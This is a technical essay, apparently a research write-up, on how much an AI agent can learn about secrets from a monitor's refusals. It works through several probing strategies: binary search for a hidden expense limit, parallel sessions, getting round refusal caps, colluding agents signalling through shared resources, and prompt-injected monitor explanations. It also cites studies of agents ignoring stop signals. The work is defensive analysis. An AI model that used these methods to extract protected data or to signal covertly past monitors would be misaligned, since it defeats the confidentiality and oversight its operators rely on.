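Let S be the secret and let Y₁, …, Yₙ be the monitor's responses to *n* tool calls. Each response is one of *k* outcomes that the agent can tell apart, so k = 2 if the agent sees only "allowed" or "refused". Let R be everything else that affects the agent's choices: its instructions, the documents in its context, any text an outsider has planted there, and the random numbers the model uses to pick its words. R and the earlier responses determine each new call.

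The chain rule of information theory splits the total information into what each item adds to the ones before it:

I(S; R, Y₁, …, Yₙ) = I(S; R) + Σ I(S; Yᵢ | R, Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁).

If R is independent of the secret, the first term is zero. Each of the others is at most the entropy of one response, and a response with *k* possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ k. The agent therefore learns at most

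n log₂ k bits.

It also can't learn more than H(S), the whole entropy of the secret. The bound still holds if the monitor makes random choices.

The second step concerns what the agent does afterwards. Let Z be anything it later writes or does, such as an email or a further series of tool calls. The agent produces Z from R and the responses, and by the data-processing inequality, no processing of data can add information about where the data came from:

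I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; R, Y₁, …, Yₙ) ≤ n log₂ k.

So an outsider who reads the agent's email learns no more about the secret than the agent did. This holds even though the agent may plan differently each time it runs, because R includes the random numbers behind its plans. Boreale and Pampaloni set aside randomized strategies for a related reason in *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*. Random moves help against an opponent who tries to predict them, but here the attacker is the only player. A randomized plan is a mixture of fixed plans, so on average it can't leak more than the fixed plan that leaks most.

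The derivation has four premises:

1. The number *k* covers every difference the agent can notice, including error codes, stated reasons and delays.
2. The number *n* covers every call whose response reaches the agent, including calls by other sessions or agents that share their results with it.
3. Everything the agent starts with, including its randomness, is independent of the secret. If the agent already knows something about the secret, the bound applies only to what it learns beyond that.
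4. The agent has no other route to the secret. For example, the data that an allowed call returns must not depend on the secret, unless *k* counts those differences too.

Deployed agents may not meet all of these conditions, but some designs make them easier to check. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a security layer in which every denial comes from a fixed set of templates. A denial contains only a coarse class of action, a reason code and hints about safe next steps, so an analyst could count the possible denials. However, the system also gives the agent short summaries of protected data to plan with, and the count of denials doesn't cover this separate route to the data.

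### Finding the expense limit

Suppose the office agent knows the confidential expense limit is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,024, with every value equally likely. The secret has an entropy of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The monitor refuses any amount above the limit, and the agent sees only whether the monitor refuses.

The agent first tries $513. If the monitor refuses, the limit is between $1 and $512; otherwise, it is between $513 and $1,024. Either way, 512 values remain. The agent next tries $257 or $769, which leaves 256. After ten checks, it has found the exact limit. Each check reveals one bit, so this strategy reaches the bound of 10 × log₂ 2 = 10 bits.

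If each call takes five seconds (an assumed figure), the agent needs 50 seconds and learns 0.2 bits per second. Under the Orange Book, a channel this slow would be acceptable in most environments, although the system should be able to audit it. A real limit is probably a round number, so the agent would need fewer calls. If only the 16 multiples of $64 were plausible, four calls would be enough.

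An agent learns far less per call if it can only test one exact value at a time. The duplicate-key check in PostgreSQL works like this, as does a password prompt. With 1,024 equally likely values, the entropy of the response is

(1/1,024) × log₂ 1,024 + (1,023/1,024) × log₂ (1,024/1,023) ≈ 0.011 bits.

At five seconds a call, the agent would need about 43 minutes on average to find the value. This supports the PostgreSQL developer's view that the leak is minor, at least when there are many possible values and the attacker can't make many calls at once.

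The 0.011 bits are an average over all possible secrets. If the agent tests the right value first, that one response reveals all ten bits, although the bound for one call is one bit. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) studies this "dynamic" leakage, meaning what an attacker learns in a particular run. It shows that a version of the data-processing inequality holds for dynamic leakage in a single step, under a condition on what the attackers know.

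### More outcomes, visible delays and parallel sessions

Suppose the monitor has a third response, "refused: more than twice the limit". The bound rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per call. The agent can nearly reach that on its first call by trying $683, because each response leaves 341 or 342 possible limits. If every call could split the remaining limits evenly in three, the agent would need only seven calls, but that isn't always possible. If the $683 succeeds, for instance, no later amount can produce all three responses, and the agent may need nine more calls.

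Delays can leak information instead of the response or in addition to it. *Online Synthesis of Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks Based On Noisy Observations* (Bang, Rosner and Bultan, 2018) gives an example much like the expense check, in which a program compares a secret buffer size with a number that the caller chooses. The program always returns zero, but it takes one second if the number is too large and two seconds if it isn't. The caller can find the size by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, just as the office agent finds the limit.

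If an agent can distinguish four lengths of delay as well as "allowed" and "refused", then k = 8 and the bound is three bits per call. If it can time calls of up to five seconds to the millisecond, there are about 10,000 combinations of response and delay, or 13.3 bits. This is more than the secret contains, so the bound no longer rules out learning the limit from a single call. In practice most of the variation in delay will be noise, but an analyst has to show this separately.

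With 100 parallel sessions, the bound is 100 bits per round of calls, or 20 bits per second. The expense check can't leak nearly that fast, because one answer can determine others. If the monitor refuses $300, for example, it will also refuse $400. Testing 100 evenly spaced amounts in the first round leaves at most 11 possible limits, and testing ten more in a second round identifies the correct one, so the agent learns all ten bits in ten seconds.

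| Attack on a ten-bit secret | Time | Average rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Halving, one session | 50 seconds | 0.2 |
| Perfect three-way splits | 35 seconds | 0.29 |
| Perfect eight-way splits | 20 seconds | 0.5 |
| Halving replaced by 100 parallel sessions | 10 seconds | 1 |
| Exact-value tests, one session | 43 minutes on average | 0.004 |

Parallel sessions are more dangerous if the agent can choose its queries freely. With a tool that accepts arbitrary search filters, an agent running 64 sessions could query a different bit of a 64-bit encryption key in each and obtain the whole key in one five-second round.

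A limit on calls therefore has to cover all the sessions and agents that share results. In *L3M*, a design for running groups of agents, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent and all the agents it starts can together spend no more than the first agent's budget. The proof covers a single batch of loans from one agent to another and would have to be extended to cover later loans. If the budget counted tool calls, an agent couldn't increase *n* by starting other agents.

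Limiting the number of refusals is much weaker than limiting the number of calls, because allowed calls also reveal information. Suppose a system stops the agent at its third refusal. The agent can start with a low amount and increase it in gradually shrinking steps. After the first refusal, it goes back to the last amount that succeeded and tries each value in turn. It can find any of the 1,024 limits this way in at most 45 calls, or under four minutes, with no more than two refusals. In general, the agent can distinguish

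1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

limits with *n* calls and at most two refusals, which is 1,036 when n = 45.

None of the attacks in the table exceeds the Orange Book's maximum of one bit per second. A company could make each check take a minute, which would slow the halving attack to 0.017 bits per second. This is too slow for the Orange Book to call for auditing, but the agent would still know the limit after ten minutes. In *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, Backes and Köpf (2008) found that the usual countermeasure to timing attacks on cryptographic hardware likewise slowed the leak, but an attacker could still eventually obtain the complete secret.

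### A fixed secret and a series of questions

Capacity assumes a sender who can choose the signals. If an administrator cooperated with the agent and moved the expense limit above or below an agreed amount before each check, the agent would receive one bit per call for as long as the two continued. As Millen pointed out, a receiver who looks too often learns less from each look, because the sender may not have had time to act. When the limit is fixed, the agent doesn't have to wait for a sender and can check as fast as the monitor responds, but it can learn only ten bits in total.

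*An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) describes this second situation. An attacker sends a series of queries to a system with a fixed secret and uses each response to choose the next query. Each query divides the possible secrets into groups, and the response shows which group contains the actual secret. The paper represents an attack strategy as a tree of these divisions.

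Their example has four possible keys and three available queries, which divide the keys as {1} and {2, 3, 4}, as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, or as {1, 2, 3} and {4}. An expense check with four possible limits produces the same divisions. The attacker starts with the middle query. If the key is 1 or 2, the attacker then uses the first query, and otherwise the last one, so two queries always identify the key.

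Köpf and Basin measure a system's resistance by

Φ(n) = the expected uncertainty that remains after the best possible attack with *n* queries.

For the expense limit, Φ(n) = 10 − n bits for up to ten calls and zero after that. This function is more useful to a company than a channel capacity because it shows how many checks an agent can make before it knows too much. Unlike the bound n log₂ k, it also accounts for which questions the agent can ask.

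The exact calculation can require a great deal of computation. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021) gives a formula in which the work grows with the number of available queries raised to the power rⁿ, where *r* is the largest number of groups in a division. With ten yes-or-no queries, that exponent is 1,024. An analyst can instead use a greedy method, which picks the most informative query at each step. This method might miss a better attack, so it can show that a system can leak at least a certain amount, but not that it can't leak more. The bound n log₂ k is often too high, but it requires no search and covers every attack that satisfies the premises.

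An agent can need far fewer queries if it chooses each one based on earlier responses. If it had to submit its whole list of amounts in advance, it would need all 1,023 amounts from $2 to $1,024 to be sure of finding the limit, instead of ten. Boreale and Pampaloni show that the fixed list needed to match an adaptive strategy is longer by at most a factor equal to the number of available queries. If the agent could instead ask about each binary digit of the limit, a fixed list of ten questions would be enough.

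### The chance of a correct guess

A small loss of entropy doesn't always mean that a secret is safe. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, compares two programs that process a random secret. For a 64-bit secret, they work as follows:

- The first program reveals the whole secret if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise only that they aren't. It leaks about 8.2 bits on average.
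- The second program always reveals the last nine bits and nothing else.

The second program leaks more by Shannon's measure, but an attacker who sees its output has only one chance in 2⁵⁵ of guessing the rest of the secret. With the first program, the attacker learns the entire secret one time in eight.

Smith therefore proposed measuring the chance of guessing correctly in one try. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability of its most likely value,

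V(S) = max p(s),

and its min-entropy is log₂ (1/V(S)). Min-entropy leakage is the amount by which this falls, on the basis of the average chance of a correct guess after the observations.

The counting argument also works for this measure. For any given R, there are at most kⁿ possible series of responses. Each series *y* contributes the largest value of Pr[y | s] p(s) to the chance of a correct guess, which is at most V(S). Adding these up gives

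V(S | Y₁, …, Yₙ) ≤ kⁿ V(S),

so *n* responses increase the chance of a correct guess by a factor of at most kⁿ, and the min-entropy leakage is again at most n log₂ k bits. Ten yes-or-no responses can raise the chance of guessing the expense limit from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. For a random 64-bit key, even an attacker who gets ten such responses and then makes a million guesses has at most about one chance in 18 billion.

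If the secret is uniform and the monitor deterministic, the chance of a correct guess is simply the number of possible series of responses divided by the number of secrets. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides, reproduces Smith's derivation of this formula. It gives the following results for the two ways of probing a ten-bit secret:

| Calls | Halving: bits remaining | Halving: chance of a correct guess | Exact tests: bits remaining | Exact tests: chance of a correct guess |
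|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9 | 0.2% | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 9.94 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 9.89 | 1.1% |

The first call doubles the chance of a correct guess under either strategy, even though halving removes a full bit of uncertainty and an exact test removes about a hundredth of a bit. After that, each halving doubles the chance again, while each exact test adds only another 1 in 1,024.

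Alvim and colleagues (2018) also note that an attacker may benefit from learning only part of a secret, or some property of it. For example, an employee who wants to get a large claim past the expense check could stop after six calls, when 16 possible limits remain, and claim the lowest. That claim would be at most $15 below the actual limit, even though the employee would have only about a 6% chance of guessing the exact limit in one try.

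### A bound for messages between agents

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) applies a similar argument to agents that collude by hiding signals in ordinary messages. In its protocol, the sender first puts each message into a restricted, structured form, and software turns this into text in a fixed way. A verifier puts each message's fields into a standard order and rejects any message that breaks the rules, for example by using an unsupported alias for a tool. This removes many of the choices a sender could use to encode a signal.

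Some channels stay partly open, including timing, tool calls and actions in the outside environment. Tailor gives each of them an allowance and proves that the accepted messages reveal at most

Σ lₜ + Σ rₜ bits,

where lₜ is the information about the hidden state in the structured form at turn *t*, and rₜ is the total of the allowances for that turn. The proof uses the chain rule to split the conversation into turns and the data-processing inequality to limit each one. The allowances are assumptions, so the bound fails if a channel carries more than its allowance. Tailor also proves a lower limit: if the rules leave *M* acceptable alternatives and the agents can use any of them as a signal, they can pass at least log₂ M bits in that turn.

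In strict tests with deterministic controls, the decoder advantage was 0.0000, which means that the tested decoder guessed the hidden state correctly no more often than someone who hadn't seen the messages. In the same tests, the estimated mutual information was at most 0.0636 bits. In broader tests with small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the decoder advantage was 0.13 for tool use and about 0.35 for planning and negotiation. Tailor treats such measurements only as evidence, because a stronger decoder might recover more.

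It is also unclear how much the full protocol adds to simpler checks. In a separate comparison, checking only message format also gave an average decoder advantage of 0.000. The strictest version of the full protocol, which produces a cryptographic proof for every message, takes a median of 27.5 seconds per turn.

Tailor's bound covers only the messages that the verifier accepts, not what a sender learns from a rejection. The verifier makes six checks in a fixed order and reports the first one that fails, so each attempt has seven possible outcomes, including acceptance. A sender that knows the rules can predict the outcome, so it learns nothing from it. But Tailor also allows for deployments that keep the rules private, in which case each attempt could reveal up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits about them.

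## Where does non-deterministic planning break the capacity argument?

A language-model agent may plan the same task differently on each run, because the model picks its words partly at random. For *n* calls with *k* possible responses each, the bound of *n* log₂ *k* bits still holds, because its proof covers randomized plans.

Non-deterministic planning causes difficulty when analysts want a figure lower than n log₂ k. They might count the agent's unpredictability as protection, or measure the leakage in one call and multiply it by the number of calls. Such steps rely on assumptions about randomness that agents often violate. The bound itself can also become too high to be useful when a language model writes the refusals.

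### Random errors

In Millen's one-bit flip machine, the other users' inputs act as noise and limit the capacity to 1 − H(q) bits per trial, where *q* is the probability that the number of those inputs is even.

Random mistakes by the monitor slow the agent down but don't stop it from finding the expense limit. Suppose the expense check gives the wrong response 10% of the time, whatever the amount. Each call then carries at most about 0.53 bits, so the agent needs at least 10/0.53, or about 19 calls, to find the ten-bit limit, instead of ten.

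A simple method is to submit each amount five times and accept the more common response. This gives the wrong result only if at least three of the five responses are wrong, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

The agent can do better by deciding as it goes along when to stop repeating an amount:

| Method | Calls | Chance of finding the exact limit |
|---|---|---|
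| Submit each amount once | 10 | 35% |
| Submit each amount five times and take the majority | 50 | 92% |
| Repeat each amount until one response is three ahead | 37 on average | 99% |

These figures assume that the monitor's mistakes are independent. If it always makes the same mistake about the same amount, repeating that amount doesn't help the agent. The agent can still try nearby amounts, though its estimate may remain uncertain by a few dollars.

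*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) gives a general formula for attacks on language models. To reach an error rate of ε, an attacker needs at least

log(1/ε) / I queries,

where I is the information each query reveals. Noise lowers I, so it raises the number of queries, but only a value of zero stops the attack. In experiments on seven models, the number of queries closely followed this formula. The attacks extracted system prompts, got around safety training or restored knowledge that developers had removed. Access to a model's reasoning, or to the scores from which it picks its words, added about half a bit per query and cut the typical number of queries for getting around safety training from thousands to tens.

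The agent's unpredictability gives even less protection than a monitor's mistakes. Even if the agent picks $731 arbitrarily, that amount is still in its context next to the monitor's response, so the agent can interpret the response. An erratic agent may waste calls on uninformative amounts, but some runs will choose informative ones by chance. The variation does act as noise for an outsider who reads only the agent's emails, but the outsider can reduce it by planting an instruction that tells the agent which amounts to try and how to report the results.

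### Nondeducibility and its counterexample

Some definitions of security ask only what low can rule out. In 1986, Sutherland proposed one called nondeducibility. As McLean (1990), in *Security Models and Information Flow*, states it, information doesn't flow from high to low if

Pr[H | L] > 0

for all high values H and low values L that can occur at all. Whatever low sees, it can't exclude anything that high might have done.

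The flip machine satisfies this definition if low sees only the stored bit, because either value is compatible with any number of inputs from high. This is true at q = 0.5, where nothing leaks, and also at q = 0.9, where the capacity is about half a bit per trial. Millen called the definition optimistic when applied this way. If low also sees the other users' inputs, it can work out whether high made an odd or even number of inputs, so the machine no longer satisfies the definition.

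Wittbold and Johnson found another problem in 1990. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong write out their counterexample as a short program in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*. It repeats three steps:

1. The system picks a random bit *x* and shows it to high.
2. High enters a bit *y*.
3. The system shows low x ⊕ y, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

Low can't tell whether high entered 0 or 1, because it doesn't know *x*. But high can send low any bit *z* by entering y = x ⊕ z:

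| Random bit *x* | Bit to send *z* | High enters *y* | Low sees x ⊕ y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Low receives *z* every time but learns nothing about high's input *y*, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever bit high is sending. The message leaks even though the input stays secret, because high sees the noise before it acts and can cancel it.

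Agents could do the same with a shared switch. Suppose any agent in the office can pause or resume the translation service with one button, and the monitor refuses translations while the service is paused. Many agents press the button at unpredictable times. If the personnel agent presses it without knowing the current state, the office agent may learn nothing from a refusal. But if the personnel agent can check the state just before the office agent's call, it can set the switch to send a full bit. Millen's formula doesn't cover this case because it requires high's inputs to be independent of everyone else's.

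Wittbold and Johnson therefore proposed to protect high's strategy, the rule by which it chooses each input from everything it has seen so far. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (2014) writes the condition as

view_L(π₁) = view_L(π₂), for all strategies π₁ and π₂ of high,

where view_L(π) is the set of everything low might see if high follows π. According to *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014), the original definition is too weak because it ignores what an attacker may know about the other side's strategy. This matters when a high agent and a low agent are working together, since they can agree on a strategy in advance.

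Even the stricter condition ignores probabilities. Suppose a monitor based on a language model refuses 99% of lookups if the colleague has a disciplinary record and 1% if not (O'Neill and colleagues use the same percentages in one of their examples). Both responses are possible in both cases, so the monitor meets the condition. But if one colleague in a hundred has a record, a single refusal raises the probability that this colleague has one from 1% to 50%, and a second, independent refusal raises it to 99%. The guarantee Biskup and Weibert proved for databases has the same weakness.

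Gray (1992) gave two definitions that take probabilities into account, one based on noninterference and a strictly stronger one based on McLean's work. In the version that O'Neill and colleagues use for programs,

Pr[low sees t | high follows π₁] = Pr[low sees t | high follows π₂]

for every series of low events *t* and all strategies π₁ and π₂. The 99% monitor fails this test, and so does Wittbold and Johnson's program. If the program stops showing the random bit to high, and the bit is a fair coin toss, it passes.

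Noise can give perfect protection if it has exactly the right distribution and the sender can't see it. Designers have added noise on purpose. In *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, Gray worked out a precise trade-off between capacity and performance for a hardware channel that can exceed 1,000 bits per second. An agent's randomness, however, wasn't designed to hide anything, and its distribution is usually unknown.

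*A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems* (Gray and Syverson, 1998) describes perfect security of this kind as an ideal that real systems are too complex to achieve while still doing their job adequately.

### Memory and feedback

Multiplying a per-call capacity by the number of calls assumes that the channel is memoryless, meaning that each output depends only on the current input. A channel has feedback if the sender's next input can depend on earlier outputs. Shannon showed that feedback doesn't increase the capacity of a memoryless channel. Alvim's thesis, *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), illustrates this with a channel that loses one bit in five, where the receiver can tell when a bit is missing. Its capacity is 0.8 bits per use with or without feedback. Feedback only makes coding easier, because the sender can repeat each lost bit until it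 arrives.

If a channel has memory, feedback can increase its capacity. Tool-calling systems often have both memory and feedback. A monitor may keep a history, as Claude Code's does when it counts denials, so its response to one call can depend on earlier ones. The agent has the earlier responses in its context and chooses its next call accordingly. If two agents cooperate, the sender gets feedback whenever it can see which of the receiver's calls the monitor refused.

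A per-call figure can be misleading, as an artificial example shows. Suppose the expense monitor tosses a coin at the start of each session and, if it lands heads, reverses every response in that session, returning "refused" instead of "allowed" and vice versa. An analyst who makes one call in each of a thousand sessions will find that the response is independent of the limit, and may conclude that the capacity is zero.

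An agent can get around this with one extra call. It first submits a claim for $1, which is always within the limit, and the response shows whether the monitor is reversing its answers. Ten more calls then reveal the limit as usual. The bound n log₂ k still holds, since it allows 11 bits for 11 calls. Its proof doesn't require a memoryless channel, because it conditions each response on all the earlier ones.

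Memory that lasts beyond a session causes a simpler problem. Suppose a company allows three expense checks per session, but the agent can save notes. The agent can then record the remaining range, continue the next day, and find the limit in its fourth session. An analyst who sets *n* to three when calculating the bound has counted too few calls.

In some systems, the secret also changes in response to what low sees. Alvim's thesis, which draws on joint work with Andrés and Palamidessi, gives the example of a website that offers either a cheap or an expensive product, which a rich or a poor buyer then takes. The offer is public, and the buyer's identity is secret. The usual calculation of capacity needs fixed probabilities of each offer for each kind of buyer. It doesn't apply here because the buyer reacts to the offer, so these probabilities depend on the buyers' habits. In the example,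 the probability that a poor buyer's purchase was the cheap product rises from 2/3 to 4/5 when poor buyers become less likely to take the expensive one.

Mutual information can also overstate the leakage in such systems. If the personnel department opens a file on any employee whose agent collects twenty refusals, refusals will predict files even though no information has left the personnel system. McLean made a similar objection to nondeducibility, which treats both directions alike and so measures shared information rather than flow from high to low.

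Alvim and colleagues propose to measure leakage by directed information, which counts only what each output reveals about the inputs up to that point:

I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁).

*Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) describes directed information as mutual information minus the dependence of each input on earlier outputs. In the personnel files example, the directed information from files to refusals is zero if the monitor ignores the files. The employee may still guess that a file exists, but only by knowing the department's rule.

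### No fixed channel to measure

An analyst of an operating system can measure the same operation a hundred thousand times on a machine in a known state. An analyst of an agent has to sample its behavior too, but the probabilities depend on the model, the prompt and everything else in the context. Tests also cover only the attacks that someone thought of. They can therefore establish a minimum for how much a system leaks, subject to sampling error, but not a maximum.

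*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same agents on 19 tasks, such as searching email and scheduling meetings. Runs tended to use the same tools in the same order, but with different arguments. For a leak through refusals, the arguments can matter more than the order. Two runs with three expense checks each look the same in a list of tool names, but an agent that tries $513, $257 and $129 can learn far more than one that tries $5, $6 and $7.

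Models' refusals also vary. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words). Another language model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get the same label.

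At temperature 0, a model should always pick the most likely word, but the label still changed between seeds for 5% to 12% of prompts. The judge accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes for one model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the majority label across all 20 responses only 92.5% of the time.

Instability also depended heavily on the topic. For the Llama model, 89% of copyright-related prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. So there is no single error rate to put into Millen's formula, and an attacker can look for requests that get consistent answers. Larsen tested small models' own refusals, so the percentages may not apply to larger models or to monitors.

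An outsider who can't see the monitor's response may still learn something from how the agent reacts. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how agents react to a "deny" signal, a line of text from a server asking AI agents to leave. An agent can ignore the signal and continue. Each agent had to connect to a server and check its free disk space.

Four models received the signal in all 20 of their trials. If an outsider sees only whether the agent finished the task, and considers a signal as likely as not, these results give the following leakage:

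| Model | Withdrew after the signal | What the outsider learns about the signal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 1 bit |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 bit |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0.55 bits |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 0.35 bits |

The calculation assumes that agents never withdraw without a signal. This is nearly right, since they finished 98 of the 100 trials that had no signal. A fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, failed to register the signal in 17 of 20 trials and ignored it in the other three.

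Even for one model and one task, 20 trials leave a lot of uncertainty. GPT-4o's true withdrawal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%, which gives a capacity of 0.32 to 0.78 bits. It withdrew in all five trials of an earlier experiment, and Munirathinam attributes the difference to sampling error.

A small change in the prompt had a much larger effect. When the system prompt said the server's owner had authorized the check, GPT-4o withdrew in only one of five trials. At that rate, the outsider would learn about 0.11 bits. GPT-4o-mini still withdrew every time, as did Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in both of its trials.

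The timing and position of a message mattered too. Munirathinam also sent a "halt" message to agents that had already started a longer task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 trials. They mentioned the message in all 20 trials where it was part of the conversation, but in none of the 20 where it came at the end of a tool's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been less obedient at the start of a task, stopped in 16 of 20 trials. An outsider who had measured how each model reacted to "deny" could not have reliably predicted how it would react to "halt".

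Software around the agent removed this variation by ending the agent's loop as soon as the message appeared. With this software, all 120 trials across six models stopped, compared with 28 of 120 without it.

All these models are well behind the current ones, and any new model or system prompt would require new measurements, but the upper limit would stay the same. If the signal can only be present or absent, an outsider who watches the agent's reaction can learn at most one bit about it.

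### Refusals written by a language model

The bound is useful only if *k* is small. In *Agentao* (2026), a system for running agents, the permission check has three outcomes: allow, ask for confirmation or deny. Each decision can therefore carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

Other systems give the agent more information. *Soteria* (2026) returns the reason for rejecting a call to the model, which then tries again. *Sapien* (2026) adds the policy itself to the agent's context, along with a rationale from the model that generated the policy. This helps the agent plan calls that the policy allows, and may help it return to the user's task after a prompt injection has misled it.

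If a language model writes the explanation, *k* is the number of different texts it could write. An explanation of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), each from a vocabulary of 100,000, could carry up to

50 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 830 bits.

That is enough for twelve 64-bit encryption keys, and four tokens would be enough for one. The bound is still correct, but it no longer rules out much. Most of those texts would be nonsense, and a real explanation would presumably carry far less. But to prove a tighter upper bound, an analyst would have to know how the model's choice of words depends on the secret.

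A long explanation can also be harmless. It can't reveal a protected record if the model that writes it was given only information that the agent may also see. *Sapien*, for example, generates its initial policy from the user's request. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), however, a verifier reads the full policy, the conversation history and the state of the user's requests, and its guidance goes into the agent's context. If the policy contained the confidential expense limit, the guidance could disclose it. Similarly, a monitor that opened a disciplinary record before deciding whether to refuse could disclose anything in the record.

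*PolicyGuide* runs its verifier at temperature 0, which makes the guidance more repeatable. This doesn't reduce the capacity bound, because even a fully repeatable model may give different explanations for different data.

The explanation for a refusal can leak a secret without mentioning it. O'Neill and colleagues describe a program that reads a secret and then outputs either 0 or 1, without specifying how it chooses. The program is secure if it tosses a coin, but it leaks if the choice depends on the secret. A model has a similar choice between "I can't open that record" and "That record isn't available". Both are acceptable refusals, and its instructions probably don't specify which to use. If the model has read the record, the contents could affect its choice without anyone intending it.

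An attacker might also influence how the monitor words its explanation. An agent under a prompt injection could ask in its request that any explanation begin with the first letter of the record. A monitor that reads both the request and the record might comply, even while correctly refusing access. If software discards the explanation and passes on only "allowed" or "refused", the monitor can send the agent at most one bit per call, apart from what the delay reveals, however many records it reads.

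## Can a refusal be made uninformative?

Even a bare "allowed" or "refused" reveals one bit, and to remove it a developer has to make the response the same whatever the secret is. The National Computer Security Center guide calls this elimination and recommends it wherever possible for channels faster than 0.1 bits per second. Where it isn't possible, the guide recommends limitation, which slows the channel without closing it.

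### Removing the difference

The lookup of a colleague's disciplinary record leaks because "forbidden" means that a record exists and "not found" means that it doesn't. A developer can remove this difference in several ways:

| Remedy | Response if a record exists | Response if there is none | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Forbidden" | "Not found" | None |
| Check a label first | "You can't search personnel files" | The same | It can't look up harmless files in that system either |
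| Give one answer for both | "No record is available to you" | The same | It can't tell a misspelled name from a missing permission |
| Keep a separate low version | "No entries" | The same | The answer is false if a record exists |

The label check works only if the label covers the whole personnel system, because a monitor that read a label on each record would have to find the record first. But a system-wide label also shuts out an employee who only wants to see their own training history. The monitor can be more precise if it uses only facts the agent may already know. For example, it could allow a lookup when the name in the request is the employee's own and refuse every other name. The agent could predict all these decisions, so they reveal nothing new.

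Giving the same answer for "forbidden" and "absent" follows the rule, in the National Computer Security Center's 1996 report on multilevel databases, that users must not be able to draw inferences from the perceived existence or absence of high data. The error code and the delay have to match as well. If a lookup takes longer when it finds a record, the monitor can return every answer after the same fixed time, but then every lookup takes as long as the slowest one. Other tools can also reveal that the record exists, as ServiceNow's search tool did by counting hidden matches.

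Merging two answers does little harm if the agent would do the same thing next after either one. The July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol describes tools that return a handle, an identifier for something the server stores, such as a shopping basket. If a handle is unknown or has expired, the server should report this in an error so that the model can create a new basket. A server could return the same error for a handle that belongs to someone else. The agent would still create a new basket, and it wouldn't learn that the other person's basket exists.

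The agent's right next step depends on why it couldn't get the disciplinary record. It should correct a misspelled name, ask the personnel department for a missing permission, and stop looking if there is no record. An agent that can't tell these cases apart may waste calls on different spellings or wrongly tell the employee that the colleague has a clean file. Wording the refusal as "No record is available to you", which is true in every case, can make that false answer less likely than "not found", which suggests that there is no record.

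None of this helps with the expense check, because its purpose is to apply the secret limit. A company could postpone the decision. The tool would answer "submitted" to every claim, and a program on the high side would compare the amount with the limit later. The agent would learn nothing from the response, although the employee would eventually find out whether the company paid. Or the company could publish a lower cutoff, such as $300, and send every larger claim to a manager. The agent could then predict the outcome, but managers would have to review the claims between $300 and the real limit.

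### Dividing what agents share

The two cooperating agents from the earlier example signal through a shared allowance of sixty translation calls a minute. To close this channel, the company has to divide the allowance by security level. Agents at the same level can share an allowance because they are allowed to communicate anyway. The company could reserve ten calls a minute for the personnel agent's level and fifty for the office agent's. The office agent's refusals would then depend only on what low agents had done.

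The drawbacks of dividing a resource among levels depend on the resource. Fixed shares of memory can go unused, but according to the guide, a UNIX system can divide the names of programs' communication objects with very little drawback, presumably because names are plentiful. A company could similarly give each level its own range of ticket numbers or session identifiers. The guide also suggests keeping separate accounting information for each level. Otherwise, an agent that can read the translation service's usage report could see how much the personnel agent had used it.

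### Separate versions and cover stories

A multilevel database can also use polyinstantiation, which means keeping a separate version of an entry for each level that needs one. This addresses the problem with duplicate keys in PostgreSQL, where refusing a new row reveals a hidden row with the same key. Overwriting the hidden row would avoid the refusal but destroy protected data. A polyinstantiated database keeps both rows and shows low users only the low one.

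In the office, every colleague would have a low-level entry reading "No entries", and the personnel department would keep any real record at the high level. The office agent would get the same answer for everyone. But if one colleague in a hundred has a record, one answer in a hundred is false, and the agent may act on it, for example by writing a reference letter stating that the colleague has never faced disciplinary action.

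Polyinstantiation works even less well for things that only one person or group can use at a time. Suppose the personnel department has secretly booked a meeting room for a disciplinary hearing. If the calendar accepts the office agent's booking for the same hour, the agent learns nothing about the hearing, but two groups will arrive at the room.

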